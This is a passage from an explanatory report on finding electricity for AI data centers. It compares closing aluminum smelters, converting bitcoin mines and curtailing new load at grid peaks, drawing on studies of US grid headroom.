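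Tomago, near Newcastle in Australia, is a similar size. It makes about 590,000 tonnes of aluminum a year and draws around 950 MW, more than a tenth of the electricity used in New South Wales. Its power contract ends in December 2028. In October 2025 Rio Tinto, the main owner, began consulting workers about closure because it had found no affordable supply for later years. Within two months the Australian government announced a plan to keep the smelter open with power from government-owned Snowy Hydro, so a data-center developer who wanted those 950 MW would have had to bid against the government.

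| Smelter | Production stopped | Power | Position in 2026 | What became available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawesville, Kentucky | 2022 | 482 MW connection | Sold, with AI due to start in late 2027 | Connection only |
| Massena East, New York | 2014 | 435 MW connection | Sale agreed but not closed | Connection only |
| New Madrid, Missouri | 2024 | About 450 MW when running | No plan announced by February | Probably connection only |
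| Mozal, Mozambique | March 2026 | Over 900 MW when running | Idle, possibly for sale | Energy, capacity and connection |
| Tomago, Australia | Still running | About 950 MW | Contract ends in 2028 | Nothing so far |

No AI company displaced a running smelter in any of these cases. The two US sales moved about 920 MW of existing grid connections toward data centers, but they did not divert any electricity.

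### Why a smelter can't stop for an afternoon

A smelter makes metal in hundreds of steel tanks called pots, which hold a bath of molten salt at about 960 °C. The electric current that separates the metal also keeps the bath hot, so a pot starts to cool as soon as the current stops. A pot can usually go without power for an hour or two without serious harm. After four or five hours the salt and the metal begin to freeze, and the carbon lining may crack as it shrinks. Workers then have to break out the solid metal and often rebuild the lining before they can use the pot again.

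In December 2016 a transmission fault cut power to the Portland smelter in Australia for more than five hours. Much of the metal in its pots froze, and the plant needed months of repairs and a government rescue to recover.

An orderly shutdown does less damage. Workers first drain most of the metal from the pots, then switch off one line of pots at a time over several days or weeks. Restarting is still slow because workers can heat and refill only a few pots a day. Beerman names long lead times, power availability and staffing as reasons Alcoa hasn't restarted the Warrick line that has been idle since 2016.

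A smelter can't shut down during the day to free up power for AI and restart at night. It can cut its load for an hour or so, and some grid operators pay smelters to be ready to do that in an emergency. To supply AI with power around the clock, a smelter would have to close at least one line of pots for months, and probably permanently.

### How fast smelters have closed in the past

Smelters have given up gigawatts within a year on three occasions since 2000, each time under much more pressure than AI companies now exert.

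The first was in the Pacific Northwest of the United States, where ten smelters bought cheap hydropower, mostly from the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells the output of the region's dams. In 2000, a drought and California's electricity crisis pushed market prices from about $30 per MWh to several hundred dollars. Smelters that had bought power for a little over $20 per MWh could earn far more by reselling it than by making aluminum, and several did. Bonneville, which was also short of power, then paid others to stay closed for up to two years, on terms that kept many of their workers on the payroll.

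By the summer of 2001 nearly all ten smelters had stopped, freeing roughly 2.5 GW in about a year. US aluminum output fell by more than a quarter between 2000 and 2001. A few plants later restarted some of their lines, but most never reopened, and Alcoa's last two closed permanently in 2021 and 2023. This is the best precedent for a negotiated diversion, since the smelters' owners accepted money to stop. It also suggests that a two-year buyout can easily become a permanent closure.

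Europe's closures began in the autumn of 2021, when gas shortages drove up electricity prices, and spread after Russia invaded Ukraine. Within about a year, smelters in the European Union had shut about half of their capacity, or around 1.1 million tonnes a year. That capacity would have drawn almost 1.9 GW. A single plant could stop much faster. Slovalco, in Slovakia, ended smelting by the end of September 2022, about six weeks after announcing that it would.

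Recovery varied with the depth of the cut. The Dunkirk smelter in France reduced output by about a fifth and was back to normal the following spring. San Ciprián in Spain stopped entirely in early 2022 under an agreement to restart two years later. The restart ran late, and the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal interrupted it, so Alcoa was planning to finish in mid-2026. Slovalco and Aldel, a smelter in the Netherlands, never restarted.

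In September 2022, low rainfall had left reservoirs short in Yunnan, a province in southwestern China that depends on hydropower. The government ordered smelters to reduce their load by 10 percent within days, and then by about 20 percent or more. A second order in February 2023 raised the cuts to around 40 percent. By then smelters had shut close to 2 million tonnes of annual capacity, which freed about 3 GW.

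Yunnan's smelters began restarting in June 2023, when the rains improved, and had restored most of the capacity by September. In November the province ordered more cuts, totaling over 1 million tonnes, which smelters began reversing the following spring. Yunnan shows that a government with enough authority can take gigawatts from smelters within weeks and return them within months. But the province was dealing with a shortage, so the cuts left no surplus for a new user.

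| Case | Power freed | Time taken | Did production return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific Northwest, 2000–01 | About 2.5 GW | About a year | Partly, and all ten plants have since closed |
| European Union, 2021–22 | About 1.9 GW | About a year, or six weeks for one plant | Partly |
| Yunnan, 2022–23 | About 3 GW | Days to weeks after each order | Yes, mostly within three months |

The American and European plants closed because electricity prices rose to several times their normal level. An AI developer offering $100 per MWh on a long contract gives a smelter much less reason to close. If AI companies paid enough, closing the smelters would take weeks. A data center takes a year or two to build, so construction would determine how long the switch took, unless the developer built next to a smelter that was still running and switched the power over at the end.

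### AI also needs the metal

Power lines, transformers, cooling systems and server racks all contain aluminum or steel, so shutting metal plants to free up electricity for AI could make it harder for the AI industry to expand. An analyst at S&P Global described electrification and data centers as the booming sectors for aluminum. Joe Quinn, who runs a center for industrial materials at SAFE, a US energy-policy group, argues that the country needs both AI and manufacturing and can't choose between them.

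At the scale of one or two gigawatts, the objection is weak. A smelter that gives up 1 GW for a year produces about 584,000 fewer tonnes of aluminum, or 0.8 percent of world output. The United States already imports about 60 percent of the aluminum it uses and could import a little more. Buyers would pay more for the metal, but data-center developers have kept building through record US prices. Smaller buyers have more trouble absorbing the higher price, and ifeng (凤凰网) reports that carmakers and other large users are switching to steel.

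The objection is much stronger against running a large share of AI on smelters' power. Diverting 30 GW from smelters, about as much as all the world's AI chips could draw at the end of 2025, would cut aluminum production by about 17.5 million tonnes a year, nearly a quarter of world output. Oplinger said in October that global stocks covered only about 42 days of demand. The shortfall would use those up in about six months if demand didn't fall. The metal price would rise long before then, and every extra $100 per tonne lets a smelter pay about $7 more per MWh, so AI companies would have to pay more for power as they displaced more smelters.

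Recycling could replace some of the lost aluminum production. Recycled metal already makes up about 80 percent of US aluminum production, and recycling plants mostly burn gas, so they barely compete with data centers for electricity. The head of one recycling company told Bloomberg that a new plant can start production 18 to 24 months after it gets its permits. But high-purity aluminum is hard to make from mixed scrap, and Hawesville was a significant supplier of it for aircraft and weapons.

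A few plants are far more important to AI than others with similar output. The cores of large electrical transformers need steel whose grains all point the same way. Cleveland-Cliffs is the only company that makes it in the United States, using electric furnaces at Butler, Pennsylvania. Closing that mill would free a modest amount of power but make transformers, which utilities already wait years for, even scarcer.

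## How much power could come from bitcoin miners?

Bitcoin miners draw about 20 GW worldwide and perhaps 8 GW in the United States, roughly six times as much as the country's aluminum smelters. Miners give up their power more readily than smelters do, because AI earns more per megawatt than mining and many miners own sites they can convert themselves. But only about 70 percent of a converted site's power reaches the AI chips. Many miners also switch off when the grid is short of power, so replacing them with a data center requires more power plants to cover those periods.

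### How much electricity miners use

Anyone can mine bitcoin without registering, so there is no complete record of how much power miners use. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) attributes the wide spread of published estimates to this lack of direct data. The center's own index estimates power use from the network's total computing power. According to the center's *Methodology*, the index assumes that miners run only profitable machines. Its lower bound is the power the network would need if every miner used the most efficient machines, and its upper bound is the power needed if they all used the least efficient machines that are still profitable.

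At the end of January 2024, the index's best guess was 19.0 GW, with a floor of 9.1 GW and a ceiling of 44.0 GW, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024).

A newer Cambridge estimate relies mainly on a survey of mining companies. Alexander Neumueller, who leads the research, put the network's use at about 190 TWh a year in December 2025, or 21.7 GW on average, up from 138 TWh in June 2024, according to The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026). The new figure is preliminary, and the companies that answered have just over half of the network's computing power.

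Miners' power use has probably fallen since then. By September 2026 the network was running at roughly 920 exahashes per second, after its first six-month decline since 2021, according to CoinShares figures reported by Asianet Newsable. An exahash is a million terahashes, so if the machines average 20 joules per terahash, somewhat less efficient than CleanSpark's fleet, they draw about 18 GW.

The US figure is less certain. The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) took Cambridge's world range for 2023 and assumed that 38 percent of mining was in the United States, which gave 25–91 TWh, or 2.9–10.4 GW. It also identified 137 individual sites from company reports and news articles, and found the maximum power of 101 of them, which totaled 10,275 MW. At 80 percent use, a level the agency based on reports from a few sites, those 101 would draw about 8.2 GW.

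Applying the same 38 percent to Cambridge's December 2025 estimate also gives 8.2 GW. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two figures describe different years and the 38 percent dates from January 2022. *How much power does bitcoin really use?* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports a lower estimate by the website BestBrokers, which works out at 5.5 GW for the United States. That estimate implies the same 38 percent share, so it is not a separate check. In 2024 the EIA began a compulsory survey of miners that might have settled the question, but it dropped the survey after the industry sued.

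### Existing sites and planned ones

Press reports in February 2026 said publicly traded miners had about 11 GW of capacity and planned about 30 GW more for AI. Only the 11 GW could be diverted. The other 30 GW would be new demand, and the miners still need grid connections and a source of power for it.

Core Scientific's campus at Pecos, Texas, would combine power from an existing bitcoin mine with additional power. The company plans 1.5 GW there, of which the mine would supply about 300 MW, or a fifth. It has contracted for another 300 MW from the local utility and intends to add more behind the meter, according to Haberler's *Bitcoin madencisi Core Scientific'ten yapay zeka ev dönüşümü*, a Turkish news report. The company is also pursuing a 10.6-mile gas pipeline for possible on-site generation, according to MarketBeat's *What Core Scientific (CORZ) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*.

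Other plans are further from completion. The chipmaker AMD has reserved the right to about 1.9 GW at Core Scientific's sites but has not contracted for it, and the company is considering another 2 GW at new sites that would get power in 2029 or later. IREN (2026), an Australian miner with sites in Texas and Canada, advertises a pipeline of more than 5 GW but aimed to have only 0.3 GW of computing capacity in place by the end of 2026.

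Few miners have switched power to AI so far. About 10 percent of the companies in the Cambridge survey had already given some power to AI, The Energy Mag reports, and over 40 percent of the rest were definitely exploring it. Neumueller cautioned that "intent to look into it is not commitment to deploy." CoinShares expected listed miners to switch off machines totaling at least 35 exahashes per second in the third quarter of 2026, about 4 percent of the network. At 16–20 joules per terahash, those machines would draw 0.6–0.7 GW.

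Many mines are also poorly located for AI. In 2024, Core Scientific judged that about 700 MW of its 1.2 GW of contracted power was close enough to large cities and fiber lines. If the same proportion held for all 8 GW of US mining, about 4.7 GW would be suitable. The proportion is probably higher now, because AI developers have become less particular about location and Core Scientific intends to convert its remaining mines.

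Converting a bitcoin mine to AI can free power on one grid while mining grows on another. When Core Scientific (2024) signed its first large AI contracts, it planned to move some of its mining machines from the converted sites to its other mines. The network also pays out a fixed number of new bitcoins however many machines compete for them, so each departure raises the remaining miners' earnings and encourages them to expand.

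### What a conversion keeps and what it replaces

A miner that converts its site to AI keeps the land, the substation and the grid connection. It often keeps the power contract too, although the utility may have to agree to new terms. These take the longest to obtain. The IEA estimates that a new transmission line in an advanced economy takes four to eight years, according to In Bitcoin We Trust's *A Bitcoin Miner Sold 3,374 BTC and Kept Just 32* (2026).

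Almost everything else has to be removed, starting with the mining machines, which are useless for AI because their chips can only calculate hashes. IREN wrote off $639 million in the year to June 2026, mainly for mining hardware it was retiring.

Next, the developer usually has to build a new hall. Mining machines run in simple sheds or shipping containers, with fans to blow the heat away. AI servers are packed much more densely, so the newest ones need liquid cooling, with pipes that carry coolant to each rack and equipment outside to get rid of the heat. The hall also needs more elaborate electrical equipment so that one fault doesn't stop the whole cluster.

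A mine converted to AI usually also needs backup power. A mine can lose power without much harm, but an AI tenant normally expects batteries and diesel generators to take over. Generators need air permits, which Core Scientific was still working to obtain for two Texas sites in November 2026.

The site also needs fiber to connect the servers to each other and to the outside world. A mine needs only an ordinary internet connection because its machines work independently. *In Bitcoin We Trust* reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, has estimated that one cluster of 32,000 chips could need around 600 miles of fiber cable. The tenant or the site's owner then installs the chips and tests the cluster before it can do paid work.

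Core Scientific estimates that the halls it is building for AMD will cost $11–12 million per megawatt, according to MarketBeat. At that rate, the 530 MW that AMD has leased would cost roughly $6 billion. The parts that a converted mine keeps cost much less. In August 2026 Core Scientific paid $444.3 million, or about $1 million per megawatt, for 40 acres in Oklahoma with a substation and agreements for up to 440 MW. Taking over a mine therefore saves a developer years of waiting but less than a tenth of the construction cost.

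Most miners can't pay for such halls from their own earnings, and miners in the Cambridge survey named capital cost as the biggest obstacle to diversifying. CoreWeave agreed to fund the work under Core Scientific's first contracts. Core Scientific has borrowed heavily for later projects, and its long-term debt rose from $1.1 billion to $4.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026 (Core Scientific, 2026).

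### How much of the site's power reaches the chips

Miners quote the size of their AI projects as either gross power, which is what the site can draw from the grid, or leasable (IT) power, which is what the tenant's computing equipment can use after allowing for cooling, electrical losses and spare capacity. In its second CoreWeave contract, Core Scientific (2024) agreed to convert 100 MW of infrastructure to deliver about 70 MW for computing. The company expected the same proportion at its other suitable sites, where 700 MW would yield 500 MW, and a slightly lower proportion at Pecos, where 1.5 GW would yield about 1 GW.

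At 70 percent, the 8 GW that US miners draw would support about 5.6 GW of AI equipment if every mine converted, or 3.3 GW if only the well-located ones did. The world's mines would support 13–15 GW. Converting every US mine would supply about 16 percent of the 49 GW of added data-center load in EPRI's medium projection, since that figure includes cooling and should be compared with gross power. (The match is loose because EPRI counts mining as part of data-center load.)

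### Promised and delivered megawatts

Core Scientific's work for CoreWeave has one of the longest track records. In June 2024 the company signed contracts for about 200 MW, due in the first half of 2025, and then for 70 MW more, due in the second half. At the start of 2026 CoreWeave was paying for only 120 MW, less than half of the 270 MW due by then.

Core Scientific then caught up quickly. A third contract in 2024 had added 112 MW for the first half of 2026 (Core Scientific, 2024), which brought the total due by June 2026 to 382 MW. CoreWeave was paying for 395 MW by the end of that month and 485 MW by the end of September. Core Scientific expects to deliver the rest of the 590 MW total by early 2027, about two and a half years after the first contract.

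The amount of power that has reached a site can make a project look more complete than it is. In March 2026 Core Scientific reported that it had energized about 350 MW, nearly three times what CoreWeave was paying for at the start of the year. Energized halls may still lack cooling, networking or chips, so the megawatts a tenant pays for are a better measure of progress.

IREN is converting part of its mining campus at Childress, Texas, for Microsoft. Under a November 2025 contract, it was to provide four 50 MW halls in stages through 2026. It had delivered the first by August 2026 and aimed to finish the other three in the fourth quarter. Kollmann's *IREN Stock Pops After Q1 AI Cloud Revenue Nearly Triples* reports that IREN's co-chief executive, Daniel Roberts, later said its 2026 contracts would reach full revenue in January 2027, or possibly as late as the end of February. He blamed the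 delay on supplier timing and a design change the customer had requested. IBTimes AU's *IREN Stock Rebounds 23% From 52-Week Low* (2026) ties it to a network upgrade for Microsoft.

| Project | Computing power promised | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific for CoreWeave | 270 MW by the end of 2025 | 120 MW in paid use at the start of 2026 |
| Same project, with third contract | 382 MW by June 2026 | 395 MW in paid use by then |
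| IREN for Microsoft | 200 MW during 2026 | 50 MW delivered, the rest expected by early 2027 |
| Core Scientific for AMD | 530 MW, half in 2027 and half in 2028 | Under construction, with first delivery due by mid-2027 |
| TeraWulf for Anthropic | 401 MW by early 2028 | In development on a former smelter site |

The delays in the first three rows lasted months, and none came from a shortage of grid power. A conversion that takes two and a half years is still fast for a developer facing a seven-year wait in Northern Virginia. As with a smelter, though, construction determines how long the conversion takes.

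### Why a miner's megawatt isn't an AI megawatt

A bitcoin miner can stop almost instantly, and it loses little more than an hour's revenue by pausing for an hour. When power becomes expensive, it often earns more by stopping. In June 2024, Core Scientific shut down parts of its fleet several times and released 23,366 MWh to local grids. That averages only about 32 MW over the month, but miners make such cuts when power is scarcest.

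Texas gives bitcoin miners particularly strong reasons to cut their power use when supply is short. Wholesale prices there can rise a hundredfold in a shortage, and the state has long based large users' transmission charges on how much power they draw during four summer peaks. Riot Platforms, one of the state's largest miners, at times cut its power use by more than 95 percent during a heat wave in August 2023. Riot reported earning $31.7 million in power credits that month, several times the value of the bitcoin it mined.

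Grid planners came to count on miners cutting their power use at peaks. By early 2024, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had a program under which large industrial users would reduce their load by up to 1,530 MW at peaks. The U.S. Energy Information Administration describes miners as major participants. If planners expect a mine to shut down on the hottest afternoons, they don't need power plants to serve it then.

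Suppose a bitcoin mine draws 500 MW at full power, about the maximum for each of two large mines at the former aluminum smelter in Rockdale, Texas. It cuts its load by 95 percent, to 25 MW, during the 100 hours of the year when the grid has the least spare capacity, and runs at full power for the other 8,660 hours, so it uses 4.33 TWh a year. An AI data center that took over the site would use the same amount of energy if it drew a constant load of just under 495 MW.

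| | Bitcoin mine | AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| Load in an ordinary hour | 500 MW | 495 MW |
| Load in the 100 tightest hours | 25 MW | 495 MW |
| Electricity used in a year | 4.33 TWh | 4.33 TWh |
| Dependable capacity needed, with a 15 percent reserve margin | 29 MW | 569 MW |

The data center uses no more electricity over the year than the mine did, but it adds 470 MW to peak demand. With the reserve margin, planners need 540 MW of extra dependable capacity. That would take nearly 700 MW of gas plants if they credit gas with 78 percent of its rating, as PJM does. Only about 350 MW of the site's power would reach the chips. In this case the conversion diverts energy and a grid connection but almost no peak capacity, even though the mine was running until it closed.

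If steady AI load replaced all the load in ERCOT's program, the Texas peak would rise by up to 1.5 GW. The increase would be smaller where miners run through the peaks, as some do when they buy power at a fixed price and gain nothing by stopping. Closing those mines does free capacity. Most of the sites that the EIA could locate were in Texas, Georgia and New York, so the way Texas miners operate doesn't represent the whole industry. However, nobody has published a reliable figure for how much US mining load switches off at peaks.

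A developer who wants power at all hours may have to pay more for it. Core Scientific agreed to pay the seller of its Oklahoma site a $40 million bonus if another 40 MW of firm capacity became available by the end of 2026. That is $1 million per megawatt, about the same rate the company paid for the rest of the site's power, land and substation.

Converting a mining site to AI also changes who gains when the site cuts its power use. A miner that owns its machines and holds a suitable power contract keeps the money it makes by switching off. Core Scientific now passes its electricity costs on to its AI tenant without a markup and profits from building fees, so it has little reason to use less power when prices are high. The tenant would save on electricity by shutting down but would leave far more expensive chips idle. Riot may soon face the same choice, because it too is entering a long-term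 lease with an AI lab, according to Protos' *Can the pivot to AI save crypto miners?* (2026).

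## How much new load can existing power plants carry if it is cut at peaks?

Existing US power plants could serve many more data centers if those data centers could switch off at peaks as readily as Texas bitcoin miners do. Estimates of the additional load range from 10 GW to over 200 GW, mainly because they assume different amounts of curtailment. Existing plants could carry about 50 GW, roughly the growth that EPRI projects for US data centers by 2030, if the new data centers were built in the best regions and could drop almost entirely off the grid for a few hours a year.

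### How Duke University's study counts headroom

The best-known estimate is from *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025). It uses hourly demand data from 2016 through 2024 for 22 balancing authorities, the organizations that match supply to demand in each part of the US grid. Together they serve about 95 percent of the country's peak load.

For each grid, they found the highest demand in any summer hour and in any winter hour of those nine years. They treated these two records as ceilings, because planners have already arranged to serve that much. They then added a constant new load to every hour and counted how much of it the grid would have to shed to stay under the ceiling:

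Curtailment rate = sum over the year of max(0, demand + L − P) ÷ (8,760 × L)

L is the new load and P is the ceiling, both in gigawatts. An hour counts as zero unless the total exceeds the ceiling. The denominator is the energy the new load would use if it ran at full power all year. The researchers averaged the nine yearly rates and adjusted L until the average matched a chosen limit. That value of L is the headroom.

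Suppose a grid has a record peak of 100 GW, and this year its demand never passes 98 GW.

| Existing demand | Hours in the year | Cut if L is 5 GW | Cut if L is 10 GW | Cut if L is 20 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 GW | 10 | 3 GW | 8 GW | 18 GW |
| 95 GW | 30 | 0 | 5 GW | 15 GW |
| 92 GW | 60 | 0 | 2 GW | 12 GW |
| 85 GW | 400 | 0 | 0 | 5 GW |
| 80 GW or less | 8,260 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Energy cut in the year | | 30 GWh | 350 GWh | 3,350 GWh |
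| Curtailment rate | | 0.07% | 0.4% | 1.9% |

A new load of 10 GW loses 350 GWh a year to cuts, or 0.4 percent of the 87,600 GWh it could use. Doubling the load to 20 GW raises that percentage almost fivefold, because the total load then also exceeds the ceiling in 400 hours when demand is fairly ordinary.

The average rate does not show how large the cut is in the worst hour. In the hour that set the record, existing demand alone equals the ceiling, so the entire new load, L, has to switch off, even if it is only 1 GW.

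### From 76 GW to 215 GW

Norris and colleagues ran the calculation for four limits. The 0.5 percent limit gives roughly 100 GW, the figure that advocates of flexible data centers usually quote.

| Limit on curtailment | US headroom | Hours a year with any cut | Hours with a cut of more than half | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 12 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 22 | 2.1 hours |
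| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 43 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 204 | 4.5 hours |

The limits on cuts used in these estimates are within the range that utilities already apply to interruptible customers, who pay less in return for accepting cuts. Two large California utilities, for instance, cap interruptions at 180 hours a year. Adding 98 GW of new load would require cuts for just under 180 hours a year, while adding 126 GW would require about twice as many.

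In 88 percent of the hours when the new load is cut, at least half of it keeps running, and in 60 percent at least three-quarters does.

At the 0.5 percent limit, PJM has the most headroom, with 18 GW. The Midwestern grid operator MISO has 15 GW, the Great Plains operator SPP and Texas have 10 GW each, and the utility Southern Company has 8 GW. These are all big systems, but headroom also depends on how demand varies over the year. A grid with a low load factor spends most of the year far below its record demand, so it has more room for its size than a grid with steady demand. The average load factor of the 22 grids was 53 percent.

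The season of the cuts also varies. In California, 92 percent of the affected hours would fall in winter, while at the utility Arizona Public Service, 92 percent would fall in summer. An operator with data centers in both places could therefore move some work between them instead of stopping it.

### What the Duke estimate leaves out

Norris and colleagues call their result a first-order estimate and warn against concluding that the country can meet its demand without new peaking plants or a bigger grid. Their biggest omission is transmission, since a data center that keeps the system under its record peak can still overload nearby lines and transformers. They also ignore how long plants take to start and how quickly they can change output.

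The ceiling is a rough guide to what a grid can serve. The researchers applied the summer record to April, May, September and October as well, although fewer plants are available in spring and autumn, when owners do much of their maintenance. In a grid with a lot of solar power, the riskiest hour may come after sunset, when demand is below its record but solar output has stopped. The formula would still count the difference between demand and the record as headroom.

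Other choices make the estimate too low. The study counts none of the reserve margin. Most of that margin has to stay unused, but a grid with more reserve than it needs could use the surplus to serve extra load. The researchers also assumed that the new load is constant, which overstates the necessary cuts if real data centers use less power at some peaks.

### A model that runs the plants hour by hour

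In 2026, Johnson and colleagues tested the same idea with a model of grid operations. The model divides the continental United States into 16 regions and covers every hour of the year, including trade between regions. They kept the fleet of power plants and batteries at its 2024 size, added 10 to 150 GW of constant load, and had the model place that load wherever it would need the least curtailment.

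The researchers priced curtailment at $100,000 per MWh so that the model would use it only after running out of other ways to balance the grid. The price isn't an estimate of what a cut would cost a data center.

They also assumed that every region had exactly the reserve margin it needed in 2024. A region can then accept new load only if the load drops off in the tightest hour or if batteries discharge in that hour instead of at another time. Rescheduling batteries makes room for 10 GW with no curtailment, about 90 percent of it in California, Texas and the southern Mountain states. As the load grows, batteries soon run short of stored energy, and at 50 GW rescheduling them cannot make room for any more.

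| New load | 10 GW | 50 GW | 100 GW | 150 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of its yearly energy cut | 0 | Under 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Hours with any cut | 0 | 16 | 146 | 459 |
| Hours with a cut of more than half | 0 | 4 | 26 | 82 |
| Hours with a cut of more than 90% | 0 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Cut in the worst hour | 0 | 79% | 97% | 98% |
| Separate events | 0 | 7 | 33 | 72 |
| Longest event | None | 5 hours | 13 hours | 26 hours |
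| Longest event in the worst region | None | 8 hours | 43 hours | 137 hours |

Except in the last row, these figures are averages across regions, weighted by the new load in each.

The results are close to Duke's. For about 100 GW of new load, both studies find that the grid would cut 0.5 percent of that load's energy. Johnson and colleagues find 146 hours with cuts, including 26 with cuts of more than half the new load, while Duke's figures are 177 and 22. A simple count and a detailed model therefore give similar estimates of how much load would fit for a given amount of curtailment, at least if developers put it in the right places. Johnson and colleagues object that a small percentage of yearly energy can still be a heavy burden.

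### What 0.25 percent can mean

Curtailing 0.25 percent of a year's load is equivalent to cutting all power for about 22 hours (0.0025 × 8,760 = 21.9). A data center could meet that obligation by going without grid power for 22 hours straight, or by cutting its load by 12.5 percent for 175 hours. If it can make the 12.5 percent cut by slowing less urgent work, it needs no extra equipment. To go without grid power, it must either shut down for most of a day or power the whole site itself.

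The results lie between these extremes. Duke's 85 hours at the 0.25 percent limit imply that about a quarter of the load is cut, on average, during those hours. But with 50 GW of new load, Johnson and colleagues find that 14 of the 16 regions have at least one hour when more than 90 percent of the load must be cut. Even with 25 GW, seven regions do.

Such hours are rare, averaging two a year with 50 GW of new load, and no region has more than six. A developer that wants to keep computing through them still needs enough on-site generators or batteries to supply almost the entire load in the worst hour. Buying these can move the need for new capacity from the grid to the developer's site without removing it, and may compete with new power plants for the same scarce equipment. An operator that can shut down completely for two hours does not need this backup supply.

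The length of a cut matters as much as its depth. With 50 GW of new load, no cut lasts longer than eight hours. With 100 GW, the longest cut in the worst region lasts almost two days, and with 150 GW it lasts nearly six days. A battery that can cover a whole site for four hours would be little help in cuts that long.

Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend that contracts specify the depth, frequency and duration of cuts, and the longest one allowed. EPRI has begun to sort data centers along these lines. *EPRI's Headroom Framework* (Manjuré, 2026) describes a most basic class, which covers rare shortages of up to five hours, and a more demanding one, which covers shortages of up to 24 hours. With 50 GW of new load, shortages would fit the most basic class in an average region but not in the worst one. With 100 GW, some regions would have shortages too long for either class.

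### What happens where developers want to build

These results assume that developers build wherever the grid has the most headroom. But developers also need land, water, workers and fiber lines, and many have already chosen their sites. Johnson and colleagues therefore ran the model twice with the 49 GW of new load in EPRI's medium projection for 2030, once with the load in the regions with the most headroom and once with it where companies have announced projects.

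About 40 percent of the announced load is in Texas and the South Atlantic. The South Atlantic, which includes Virginia, would receive about 13 GW, compared with less than 4 GW under the best allocation. With no new plants, it would need to cut about 2 percent of the new load's energy, in more than 550 hours spread over 88 events. The Ohio Valley would cut 0.6 percent and Texas 0.2 percent. Under the best allocation, every region would cut less than 0.1 percent.

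Six regions exceed 0.1 percent when the load follows the announcements: the South Atlantic, Texas, the Ohio Valley, the Pacific region, and the eastern and northern parts of the Midwestern grid. The other ten stay below that level, so existing plants could carry those regions' share of the 49 GW with few hours of curtailment. Most regions would still have at least one hour when the load is cut by over 90 percent.

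A developer might accept worse terms than these. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center's full yearly cost is $8.5 million per megawatt, so losing 2 percent of the computing would waste about $170,000 per megawatt a year, which is cheap compared with waiting several years to open. The number and length of the cuts would be harder to manage. The cuts would average more than six hours each, and their yearly total would be three times California's cap for interruptible customers.

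### Running coal and gas plants harder

Most of the plants that stand idle outside the peaks burn coal or gas, so those fuels would supply most of the roughly 440 TWh that a constant 50 GW load uses in a year. Nuclear plants already run almost all the time, and wind and solar plants can't produce more than the weather allows.

At 150 GW, the new load would use about 1,300 TWh a year. The coal fleet could add only about 790 TWh a year, so gas plants would have to supply much of the rest. Johnson and colleagues didn't check whether suppliers could deliver the fuel, which matters most for gas in cold weather, when homes also need it for heating.

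Grid operators normally run the cheapest available plants first and add more expensive ones as demand rises. The last plant they need sets the wholesale price of energy, so heavier use of an unchanged fleet raises the price. Johnson and colleagues compared an unchanged fleet with a case in which companies could build new plants for the same load. The price difference is small at 50 GW of new load, but reaches 4 percent at 75 GW and 28 percent at 150 GW. These figures exclude what customers pay for capacity at the peak.

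Serving the new load also raises emissions. Whether or not companies build new plants, the power it uses is dirtier than today's grid average. Building new plants would lower that power's emissions per megawatt-hour by up to 24 percent, mainly because efficient new gas plants would displace old coal plants. This comparison excludes any diesel or gas generators that data centers run during cuts.

The South Atlantic has the largest increase. Serving the announced load there without new plants would add about 70 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, compared with 10 million under the best allocation, and would raise the region's wholesale energy price by about 7 percent. Existing coal and gas plants in the region would supply about three-quarters of the energy, and imports would supply the rest. The added emissions equal over 0.8 tonnes per MWh generated locally, which suggests that most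 of the local generation would come from coal. In Texas, existing gas plants would serve the load under either allocation, and prices would differ by only about 1 percent.

Leaving the fleet unchanged saves the power system money, because the extra fuel costs less than new plants across the whole range of loads. But Johnson and colleagues left out what data centers would spend on backup power or lose by shutting down, so their comparison doesn't show which approach is cheaper overall.

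### Is 50 GW too high or too low?

Johnson and colleagues describe their figures as upper bounds, and most of their simplifications do inflate headroom. They used weather from 2024 alone, so the results don't account for hot, windless weeks worse than any that year. The model also uses advance information about every shortage, whereas a real operator has to decide when to charge batteries without knowing the next day's demand. They also assumed that data centers can cut all of their load on request and that other customers' demand doesn't grow.

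Two of the researchers' assumptions push the estimate down. They don't count any reserves a region had in 2024 beyond what it needed, an assumption they call central to the results. They also left out other customers who could cut their load at peaks, such as factories and owners of electric cars. The "upper bound" label is therefore too strong. The estimate that 10 GW fits without any curtailment is especially sensitive to the reserves assumption, because counting spare reserves in even a few large regions would raise it.

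Even so, 50 GW is more likely to be too high than too low, because the model ignores transmission limits inside each region. Johnson and colleagues think this is probably the largest upward bias. They cite an earlier EPRI study which found that transmission bottlenecks significantly reduce headroom. That study compared different sites and transmission scenarios using a simplified model of the Texas grid in 2030, according to EPRI's *Thought Leadership*.

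T&D World's *Aligning Transmission Investment with Development Realities* (2025) reports an analysis of Texas that found only 17 percent of substations had capacity for growth. A region can therefore have several gigawatts of idle generation but few places where a large data center can use it. Cutting load at the regional peak may not help, because a local line may reach its limit at a different hour.

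The country built only about 350 miles of new high-voltage line a year from 2020 to 2023, down from 1,700 miles a year in the early 2010s, according to Manjuré. EPRI's *A Proposed Framework to Assess Headroom for Integrating Data Centers* sets out a fuller method that starts with the odds of a shortage and then simulates plants and power flows at individual points on the grid. That would be a much better basis for approving a project than any national total.

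### How much construction does flexibility avoid?

Headroom studies assume that nobody builds new plants. But utilities will keep building, so other researchers have estimated how much less utilities would need to build if data centers were flexible. They used capacity-expansion models, which find the cheapest combination of new and existing plants.

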